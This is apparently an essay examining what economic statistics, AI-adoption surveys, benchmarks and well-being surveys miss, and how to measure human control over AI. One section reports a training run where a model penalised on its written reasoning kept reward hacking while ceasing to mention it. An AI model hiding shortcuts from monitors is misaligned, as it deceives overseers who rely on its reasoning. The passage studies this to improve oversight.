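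Groups can narrow their values even when nobody imposes a metric on them. In a slightly fictionalised example, Nguyen describes humanities staff who united to defend their departments from budget cuts. They agreed to ask for 5 percent more posts and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to ask for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but a changing set of representatives could not have tracked those for years. He calls this value swamping and attributes it to the size of the group. He proposes sharing precise targets for problems such as climate change and vaccination, and leaving fitness, music and family life to individuals and small communities.

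### The case for numbers

Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) explains why people who distrust officials and experts often welcome figures. An expert who relies on personal judgement can favour friends, and an outsider will struggle to prove it. A fixed rule gives the outsider something to check. Equal measures, for example, would have helped a French tenant whose lord heaped the bushels. Porter also recognises that officials use figures to avoid responsibility for their own decisions.

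A Florida school district provides strong evidence that measurement can protect children whom adults overlook. The district had relied on teachers and parents to nominate children for gifted classes, then began testing every second-grader. David Card and Laura Giuliano report in *Universal Screening Increases the Representation of Low-Income and Minority Students in Gifted Education* (2016) that the share of disadvantaged pupils in those classes rose by 180 percent, with no change in the minimum standards. Teachers and parents had been missing many of these children, though the test no doubt missed some kinds of talent too.

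Nguyen accepts this side of the argument. He tells Mounk that a blunt figure can force a sexist institution to face the facts, for instance by showing that only 5 percent of its staff are women although women do the job equally well. But he worries that outsiders often cannot tell bias from expertise. For years he thought hard bop, a fast and complex style of jazz, was random noise and its admirers were pretending, until he learned to hear it. A rule that overrides experts is therefore safest where outsiders can eventually check the results, as they can with a child's progress but not with a taste for jazz.

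Economists add that refusing to value a good often means valuing it at zero. If planners leave a river's beauty out of the calculation for a dam, they treat the beauty as worthless. The park service's 12.5 cents was arbitrary, but leaving out visitors' enjoyment would also have been arbitrary, and less accurate.

After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill in Alaska. The median answer was about $31, or $2.8 billion across the country, mostly from people who would never visit that coast. But answers to such surveys can hardly change with the amount of good being done. When William Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to keep birds from dying in oil-polluted ponds, the average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to have been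 expressing a general concern for birds rather than a price per bird. The surveys show that the value is well above zero, but they are a much less reliable measure of the amount.

The argument that unmeasured goods are counted as zero also assumes that someone will decide by adding up costs and benefits. A law against selling votes doesn't put a price on them, but it doesn't treat them as worthless either. Rules like this protect a good without measuring it, but they give little help when two protected goods conflict, and they can hide how much people give up to keep those goods.

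### Friendship, dignity, meaning, trust and beauty

Dignity is the strongest candidate for a good that cannot be counted. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that a thing with dignity, unlike a thing with a price, has no equivalent that could replace it. On this view dignity is a status that every person has, not an amount to increase, and saving time could not make up for humiliating a patient. A hospital should count how often staff leave patients undressed in corridors, but a low count would not entitle staff to do it again. This argument depends on Kant's view, which anyone who thinks that all goods trade off against each other will reject.

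The best argument that friendship resists counting is that payment and scorekeeping change it. A companion who stays for the money is doing a job, and friends who keep track of favours begin to treat each other as creditors. This is a strong reason for friends not to keep score, but a researcher can still ask both of them how often they meet. The claim that friendship shares no scale with money is weaker, given Chang's reply.

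What something means to people depends heavily on context, which makes it hard to measure. Kommers and colleagues note that economic statistics can record the purchase of a house but not the choice of a home and what it implies for a family's life. Psychologists do ask people to rate how meaningful their lives are. A fall in the ratings would be a useful warning, but it would not show what had lost its meaning or why. Context is therefore a strong reason to doubt that we can measure what something means to people, but a weak reason to doubt that we can measure whether they find their lives meaningful.

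Trust is the easiest of the five to count. Pollsters have asked about it for decades, and economists test it by watching whether people hand money to strangers who could keep it. Trust grows slowly and exists between people, so there is reason to measure it for longer and ask both sides. But monitoring can reduce it. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let one person in each pair require the other to hand over a small minimum sum. Most people gave less when their partner imposed the minimum than when their partner trusted them to choose. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that experts may invent reasons when they have to justify themselves to people without their training. In Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), Nguyen concludes that institutions give up trust to gain transparency. This is a moderately strong reason to measure trust sparingly, but not a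 reason to think it can't be counted.

Some kinds of beauty are fairly easy to measure. Edward Vessel and colleagues found in 2018 that people agree much more about the beauty of faces and landscapes than about artworks and buildings, so a survey can be a useful measure of a view's beauty. Context matters far more for beauty that few people have learned to see. Mounk argues that markets can serve such tastes if enough buyers share them, and cites the high price of an excellent croissant. Nguyen responds with the example of his wife's grandparents' house in San Diego. Her grandfather, a naval engineer, had built hidden staircases and secret rooms, and the couple had planted an elaborate food garden. After they died, the family sold the house to developers, who tore out the secret passages and replaced the garden with concrete and grass because they expected most buyers to prefer that.

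## What economic statistics and well-being surveys count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a given period. When the family sold the San Diego house, the price added nothing to GDP because the house already existed. The estate agent's fee counted, as did the work of tearing out the secret passages and pouring the concrete, but nothing was subtracted for the loss of the garden. GDP will be one of the main figures people use to judge whether AI is making life better, along with surveys of AI use, estimates of time saved, and the AI models' scores.

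### GDP and productivity

National statistics offices publish GDP every quarter, and in the United States it passed an annual rate of $30 trillion in 2025. In *Socializing Data*, the economist Diane Coyle (2022) does not think GDP has been a terrible measure of progress, since people now have better health, more leisure and more comfortable homes than earlier generations. But its designers in the 1940s placed housework and nature outside "the economy". Britain's statistics office later valued the country's unpaid household work in 2016 at £1.24 trillion, or 63 percent of GDP.

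If someone who used to ask a friend for advice starts paying $20 a month for a chatbot, GDP rises by $240 a year, whether or not the friendship suffers. GDP falls when a traveller replaces a paid interpreter with a free app, even if the app works better.

Economists have tried to value free services by asking how much money people would accept to give them up. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers found in 2019 that the typical American wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. But these amounts can be misleading as measures of well-being. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, the typical user asked for about $100, yet those who left reported slightly higher well-being than those who stayed. Adding the $100 to GDP would have counted Facebook as a benefit to users, even though their own reports showed a small harm.

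Coyle points out that digital services fit the old statistical categories badly, so governments find the economy harder to read even though they have more data. The international rules for national accounts, which the UN revised in 2025, now treat data as an asset and list AI separately within software. They also count the depletion of natural resources as a cost, but this lowers only net domestic product, not the more familiar GDP. Both figures still exclude most unpaid housework.

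Productivity is output per hour worked, so it has the same gaps as measures of output, and it can also miss changes in quality. If doctors use AI to see a fifth more patients in the same hours but listen to each one less, measured productivity rises by up to a fifth unless someone adjusts for quality. Productivity gains from AI have been small so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

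Neither figure can serve as a held-out measure, because governments design tax breaks and public works to raise GDP and can lose power over bad economic figures.

### How many people use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks. It divides a pool of 1.2 million firms into groups of 200,000, so each firm answers every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 24.6 percent of firms in the survey for late September and early October 2026 had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was about 41 percent.

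The measured share of firms using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, after a presidential order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence or SI", adding the old name in brackets. A firm that said yes in July because of its customer-service software may hesitate to say it uses super intelligence.

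The choice of unit matters even more. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) discusses three US surveys from late 2025 that put AI adoption at 18, 41 and 78 percent. The first counted firms, the second counted workers who used AI themselves, and the third counted firms but weighted them by number of employees. Imagine a town with a factory of 910 workers and nine shops of ten workers each. If only the factory uses AI, and only ten of its workers use it themselves, adoption is 10 percent by the first method, 1 percent by the second and 91 percent by the third.

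Every quarter the polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI. In August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 16 percent used it daily, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 53 percent at least a few times a year. In May, 65 percent of employees at organisations that had adopted AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

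Almost any good could decline without changing these figures, because they record whether people use AI, not what happens when they do. A law firm that uses AI to double-check contracts counts the same as one where nobody can check a contract any longer. The Census Bureau also asked firms about jobs in a survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Tabarrok reports that 95.7 percent of firms saw no effect of AI on their total employment in the six months before they answered. This is reassuring about jobs, but it would not show whether junior staff are losing practice, as Catalini and colleagues predict.

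Slow publication is another weakness. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) draws on a Census household survey in which 42 percent of people reported a productivity boost from AI. The Census Bureau collected the answers in June 2025 and released them in April 2026, by which time people were using different models.

### Hours saved and ideas untested

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at Google, reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Some 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

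Among scientists who save time by using AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output, Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

A bigger backlog of ideas can be useful. A laboratory that used to have three decent ideas a year and now has thirty can test the best three. But if the extra ideas are poor, the longer list doesn't help, and the survey cannot distinguish these cases. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, which may be the more serious finding. A field could save more hours every year while fewer people in it try anything that might fail, and the discoveries it missed as a result could go unnoticed.

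The scientists also estimated the seven hours themselves, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In 2025 METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each one. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save. The scientists also came from online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI.

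The average time AI saves workers does not show how unevenly the savings are distributed. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 55 percent of workers did not use AI regularly. The 9 percent who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of the hours saved.

Measures of hours saved don't show what people used to do in those hours. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent AI users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, and that most noticed no change in how much they collaborate. Yet *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* (Hale, 2026) describes employees asking AI the questions they once asked colleagues. Both could be true if people don't think of a two-minute question across a desk as collaboration. A time-saving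 survey would record those two minutes as a gain, though the exchange may also have helped a new employee get to know the person at the next desk.

### Scores for the models

Developers usually announce a new AI model with its benchmark scores, which give the share of test questions it answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a score can leave out. The researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The researchers used these attempts to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

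The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try but averaged only 85.8 percent on the stricter test, in which every answer had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter test. A company that wanted to run a process unattended would care more about the second gap.

Some of the drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 99 percent of the time, with errors at random, gets 16 in a row right only 85 percent of the time:

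0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85

People would do much worse by this standard. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer one question from each family, and their answers were right 90.8 percent of the time. If their errors were random too, they would get 16 in a row right about 21 percent of the time. So the test shows that the models are less reliable than their headline scores suggest, but it doesn't show that they are less reliable than people. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use.

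Keeping 432 of the benchmark's questions private stops developers from training models on the answers. But the benchmark also has a public leaderboard, and once developers compete for a place on it, the score is no longer a held-out measure, even if the questions stay secret. A better score also would not show how the model affects its users, such as whether pupils learn anything from it.

### Asking people how their lives are going

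Well-being surveys ask people about their lives. Gallup polls about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 140 countries. It asks them to imagine a ladder numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they are on. The annual *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by their average answer over three years. The 2026 edition, which focused on social media, ranked Finland first, as has every edition since 2018.

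An average of this kind moves only if a loss is large or widespread. If answers within a country have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average of 3,000 answers is

2 / √3,000 ≈ 0.04

which gives a margin of error of about 0.07 in either direction. Suppose AI companions ruin the lives of one person in a hundred, moving each of them down three steps. The national average falls by 0.03, well within the margin. The severe cases that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations with Claude were much rarer than that.

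August Nilsson and colleagues reported in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (2024) that people who read the ladder question thought more about money and status than people who read versions without the ladder. Someone who had lost friends but got a raise might choose the same step as before.

In the Global Flourishing Study, people rate their happiness, health, sense of purpose, character, relationships and financial security. Researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities run the study with Gallup, which interviews the same people each year, more than 200,000 of them in 22 countries and territories. In the first results, published in 2025, Indonesia scored highest overall and Japan lowest, and people in richer countries often reported less meaning in life. Because the study follows individuals, researchers could use it to compare someone's relationships before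 and after they began to rely on AI, which they couldn't do with a ranking of countries. But most of the first interviews took place in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so some people had already begun to rely on AI.

The United Nations is working on measures for governments to use alongside GDP. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, member states asked for a limited number of indicators that would suit every country. In May 2025 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a group of experts led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig to recommend them. Governments then have to negotiate over the group's recommendations.

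A short list of indicators doesn't need the weights that a single index does, but a minister with one budget must still decide how much each indicator is worth. Coyle gives the example of public housing, which officials may allocate by need or by ability to pay the rent. Politicians often leave such priorities vague, because people who disagree about the principle can still agree on most of the families who should be housed. To write a formula, politicians would have to settle the principle. And if governments try to raise their scores on the new indicators, as they did with the Human Development Index, the indicators will be less useful as a check.

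### Can people's answers be trusted?

People get used to things, so their ratings may recover from a loss that has not gone away. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than a comparison group. Larger studies have found less adaptation. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in Germany and Britain who became disabled and found a lasting drop in life satisfaction, and Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) found that Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later.

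When people do adapt, a high rating may be accurate, because they do feel better. The economist Amartya Sen objects that feeling better isn't all that matters. People with little hope of change often learn to be content with very little, and their contentment doesn't show that they have enough. This objection applies especially to AI, because people can lose the ability to judge a doctor's advice or understand how their town sets its budget without feeling any pain. Refining the survey question wouldn't resolve the problem, which is a reason not to rely on satisfaction alone.

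A second difficulty is that the scale can shift. Someone who answered 7 in both 2019 and 2026 may have changed their idea of a 10. Researchers can check for this by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary person's life, or by asking people to rate their own past again. The first method assumes that people judge a stranger's life as they judge their own, and the second relies on memory. The shift would do the most harm if AI caused it. A person who spends a year with an always patient chatbot may come to expect more or less of friends, which would change how they rate their friendships for reasons unrelated to the friends.

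Comparing different people raises a further problem, which Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang set out in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Suppose people can rate their happiness as 1, 2 or 3. In one town everybody answers 2, and in another half answer 1 and half answer 3. The averages are equal, but which town is happier depends on the size of the steps between ratings, which the survey doesn't measure. The second town is happier if the step from 2 to 3 is much bigger than the step from 1 to 2, and the first is happier if it is much smaller.

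Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) used records of about 700,000 people in three countries and found that the lower people rated a job, a partner or a home, the more likely they were to leave later. The relationship was close to a straight line, which would be surprising if the steps on the rating scale were very unequal or if everyone used the numbers differently. This gives some support for using ratings to compare large groups, but less where people cannot leave or do not know that anything is missing.

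### Surveys about AI, relationships and meaning

Few surveys directly cover how AI affects the goods that are hardest to count, and those that do mostly collect opinions. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how AI would affect people's ability to form meaningful relationships. Half expected AI to worsen it and 5 percent expected AI to improve it. These answers measure public worry, which may be well founded, but not the state of anyone's friendships.

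In a four-week trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and asked about their loneliness before and after. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more, and the trial had no group without a chatbot.

For work, the best regular source is Gallup's measure of engagement, meaning involvement in and enthusiasm for one's job. Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* puts it at 31 percent for the first half of 2026, the same as in 2025. Although the total was flat, more people said they knew what was expected of them, and slightly fewer felt that their opinions counted or that they were connected to their organisation's purpose. This is roughly what one would expect if work were becoming better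 specified and less meaningful, but the changes are small and could have many causes.

In organisations that have adopted AI, engagement is eight points higher among employees who use it at least weekly than among others, and Gallup attributes part of the difference to AI. But enthusiastic workers may just be quicker to try new tools, and *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that people who use AI at work were more likely to hold good jobs already. *US workers are less engaged at their jobs than ever* (Moore, 2026) reports that many workers blame AI for low engagement. However, engagement peaked in 2020 and had fallen to 31 percent by 2024, when far fewer people used AI at work, so AI can't be the main cause of that fall.

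### The audit

The table sets the indicators side by side. Measures of people's control over institutions need separate treatment and are not in it.

| Indicator | What it counts | What it would miss | Does a held-out measure exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Market value of finished goods and services | Unpaid care, most free services, damage to nature | Partly: household accounts and surveys of how people spend their time |
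| Productivity | Output per hour worked | Quality that nobody prices, and lost practice for junior staff | In some services, such as independent exams for schools |
| Business adoption | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | What they used it for, and whether they could stop | No |
| Worker adoption | How often employees use AI | Skills, and help between colleagues | Partly: national surveys of engagement |
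| Hours saved | Users' own estimates | What filled the hours before, and a drift to safer questions | Timed trials check the hours, but nothing regular checks the questions |
| Model benchmarks | Correct answers to set questions | Unreliable performance, and effects on users | Briefly, until developers compete on the new test |
| Life satisfaction | Each person's rating of their whole life | Severe losses to a few people, and losses nobody feels | It can serve as one while few officials are rewarded for raising it |
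| Global Flourishing Study | Ratings of health, purpose, character, relationships and finances | What friends share, and changes before 2023 | It can serve as one for the economic indicators |

Figures on AI use are available soonest but are the least informative about people's lives. Well-being surveys are a better check because little money depends on them, but their results change slowly and reflect only the losses that people feel.

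### What more money could repair

Bigger samples would solve part of the problem. A country would need about 70,000 answers instead of 3,000 to bring the margin of error on the ladder down to 0.015, half the drop in the AI companion example. It would be cheaper to survey heavy users of AI companions separately and compare them with similar people who don't use them, ideally after offering access at random.

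The US government already measures time with friends. Every year since 2003, it has surveyed a sample of Americans about how they spent a full day, hour by hour. Viji Kannan and Peter Veazie (2023) found from this survey that time with friends fell from about 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 34 in 2019, before the pandemic and chatbots. GDP grew for most of that period. For a modest sum, the survey could also ask when people were talking to an AI system. Researchers could interview both members of a friendship, periodically test workers without their software, and have independent scientists judge the ambition of a sample of new projects.

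More funding would also protect the surveys from AI-generated responses. Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered online surveys as an invented person and passed 99.8 percent of the standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents. Cheap online panels are the most exposed. Surveys that choose people at random and contact them by post or in person are much safer but cost much more.

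Some omissions would remain even with unlimited funding. Nobody can go back and ask people in 2021 how often they asked a colleague for help, and as AI spreads, it gets harder to find anyone who could stand in for them. If Raz is right, no survey could settle how much friendship makes up for a loss of meaning. Value capture would also be hard to detect. An interviewer with enough time might notice that someone no longer mentions things they used to love, but only if an earlier interviewer had asked about those things.

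## Indicators of human control

A country could do well on every indicator from GDP to life satisfaction even after its people had lost the ability to change what its institutions do. Researchers would have to measure control itself to detect that loss, but most available figures cover only its formal side.

### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the authority to decide, such as a vote, a signature or a right of appeal. Effective control depends on whether the people with that authority could have understood a decision, refused it or reversed it. In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

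The number of software decisions that clerks change can't show whether the clerks have effective control unless someone finds out independently how often the software is wrong. Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions and clerks change 20 of them. If only those 20 were wrong, the clerks caught every mistake, but if 200 were wrong, they missed at least 180.

The time people spend on a decision can be a better indicator of their control over it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine tests.

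Officials can also lose effective control before any case reaches them. The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Governance in AI* points out that design choices in a purchased system, such as the threshold for flagging someone, can set public policy. Yet many agencies buy these systems without consulting the public on the design or learning much about it themselves. If voters then replace the minister, the new one inherits a threshold that nobody in the ministry chose.

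Good records don't guarantee control. *The Khipu Problem* (Tallam, 2026) compares them to the knotted cords the Incas used for record-keeping, many of which survive although the practice of reading them has died out. An institution could likewise keep every log and approval from an AI system and still be unable to work out who authorised an action and on what evidence. By Tallam's standard, a later reader should be able to recover these facts without relying on staff memories. An auditor could test this by asking an outsider to find them in old case files.

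People can hand decisions to a machine without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that they may still be able to make the important decisions, replace the system and revise the whole arrangement. It also notes that there is no agreed measure of the capacity to control AI.

### Four proposed metrics

Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them, and propose several metrics for tracking human influence. For four of these, the table describes one imaginary world in which the metric would be falsely reassuring and another in which it would be falsely alarming.

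| Metric | Looks healthy, but control has gone | Looks alarming, but control is intact |
|---|---|---|
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Directors vote on every decision, but AI writes all the options and no director can tell a good one from a bad one. | AI makes most of a supermarket chain's decisions about prices and suppliers. Managers set the limits, check samples and can run the shops without it. |
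| Unsupervised spending by AI | A clerk approves every payment, at a rate of 2,000 a day, or one every 14 seconds. | AI spends billions on electricity without asking anyone, but within budgets that people set and under contracts they can cancel overnight. |
| Share of popular culture made by people | People write every song, but an algorithm chooses which ones anyone hears, and songwriters have learned to write for it. | AI produces most films, at the request of viewers who know what they want and often reject the result. |
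| Complexity of legislation | A one-page law tells an agency to pay benefits "fairly", and an AI system that nobody understands decides what that means. | The tax code runs to thousands of pages, but citizens can get reliable explanations, win appeals and persuade parliament to change it. |

All four metrics describe what happened, but control depends on what people could have done instead. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this difficulty and list as an open question how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They also note that researchers often lack an outside reference point for judging how well a social system serves people.

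Unsupervised spending is probably the most useful of the four, because payments leave records and a sudden rise would be a good reason to investigate. Complexity of legislation is the weakest, because most citizens were unable to follow tax law long before AI. Any of the metrics would become less useful if it were made a legal limit. For example, if a law capped the share of decisions that AI could make, a company could comply by having a person sign off on the AI's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look for ways around limits that cost them money.

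### Skill without the machine

People can hardly refuse or replace a system's work if they can no longer do or judge it themselves. The best-known evidence that AI weakens a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera. Hospitals often judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

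*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them spot growths. The study compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate for these growths fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be small.

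Other changes might explain it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the patients or the season may have made a difference.

The examinations that did use AI partly support these doubts. Healthcare in Europe reports that their detection rate was 25.3 percent, also below the original 28.4 percent. If only skill changed, the doctors lost more of it in three months than the AI could make up for. A heavier workload would be a simpler explanation for both lower rates, though the gap between 28.4 and 25.3 percent is small enough to be chance. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, suggests that earlier trials may have made AI look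 too good, because the doctors working without it had already lost some skill by using it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI, and some research suggests the opposite. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six endoscopists. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal". Perhaps AI helps beginners learn to see growths and makes experts less attentive, but nobody has shown this.

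Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A person needs these last two skills to supervise an automatic system.

Researchers could measure these skills only because people sometimes worked without the machine. A hospital that used AI for every patient would have no unassisted detection rate, and its overall rate could rise while its doctors' own ability fell.

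### Whether reviewers really review

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. A hospital's records would have listed all of these cases as reviewed by a radiologist.

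The experiment contained far more errors than a good system would make, and rare errors are harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object. People missed 7 percent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. If people who check AI behave the same way, they will get worse at it as the AI improves. Patients could still be safer, even though the reviewers would have less effective control, because fewer errors would get through. With errors in 50 of every 100 cases, reviewers who miss 7 percent let 3.5 through, whereas with an error in one of every 100 cases, reviewers who miss 30 percent let only 0.3 through.

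Human review can also work well. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although they did not know about the fault. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they did not depend on the score alone.

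### A penalty on written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives reviewers something else to check. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a higher score, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

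- Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen open discussion of shortcuts fall sharply and might have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, in line with the signs in the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 of them silent) there would have been 126 at the end (46 silent).

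The penalty improved only the legible part of the model's behaviour. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, while still taking them and keeping the score they earned. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. Written reasoning can work as a held-out measure, but developers spoil it when they reward or punish its content. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the penalised run as an example of why Google does not penalise the content of its models' reasoning.

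Google could see the problem because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. The exact percentages may not apply to larger models, but similar accidents have affected models that people use. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to its training reward and took a long time to notice.

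### Reversing course

Institutions seldom find out whether they can go back to an older way of working until they have to. In May 2021 criminals encrypted the computers of Ireland's public health service. Staff went back to pen and paper, hospitals cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took about four months. The attack had nothing to do with AI, but in a similar attack, a hospital that relied on AI to read scans could still keep records on paper but would have no one to read the scans if it no longer employed radiologists.

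In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the legal basis for sorting unemployed people, and the government abolished the system the following year. The job centres still had clerks who could assess people, and the court did not answer to the ministry that ran the system. So the country kept effective control over the system as a whole, even though clerks hardly ever changed a decision, and the number of changed decisions would not have shown this.

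Lost skills can return as long as somebody still has them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS.

The time and money needed to return to working without an AI would measure reversibility more directly than a written plan. A benefits office could switch off its AI for a day and count the claims that staff decide by hand. If they get through 300 of the usual 1,000, the office knows that a longer failure would add 700 claims a day to its backlog. It can then decide whether to keep more trained staff.

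### Governing by inquiry

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that Goodhart's law applies to any test of AI, because a model can adapt to whatever evaluators look for even if no one intends it to. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Gasser and colleagues agree that better tests are necessary, but think regulators should also keep asking whether they can still trust the tests they have. They call this approach "oversight as inquiry" and base it on three principles.

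- **Reflexive oversight.** Regulators specify how people will review a system instead of setting a fixed target. If a platform maximises engagement, its engineers would meet regularly with independent researchers and affected users to ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure.
- **Metrics pluralism.** Evaluators keep several measures separate, so that a gain on one cannot hide a loss on another. For hiring software, they might report accuracy, equal selection rates across groups, and stability when the applicants change.
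- **Learning from metric decay.** When a measure fails, evaluators study how the system adapted to it before they replace it. Every major evaluation framework expires unless someone shows that it still works.

Gasser and colleagues admit that institutions cannot yet work this way, so nobody can judge the proposal by its results. But it can be tested against past cases. Google's training run supports the second principle, because the model's reasoning and its solutions gave opposite impressions and only comparing them exposed the problem.

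Two of Gasser and colleagues' own cases fit less well. In one, Volkswagen designed software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test ended. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the high emissions in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They needed a measurement that the company had not prepared for, and a review panel without such a measurement would probably have learned nothing.

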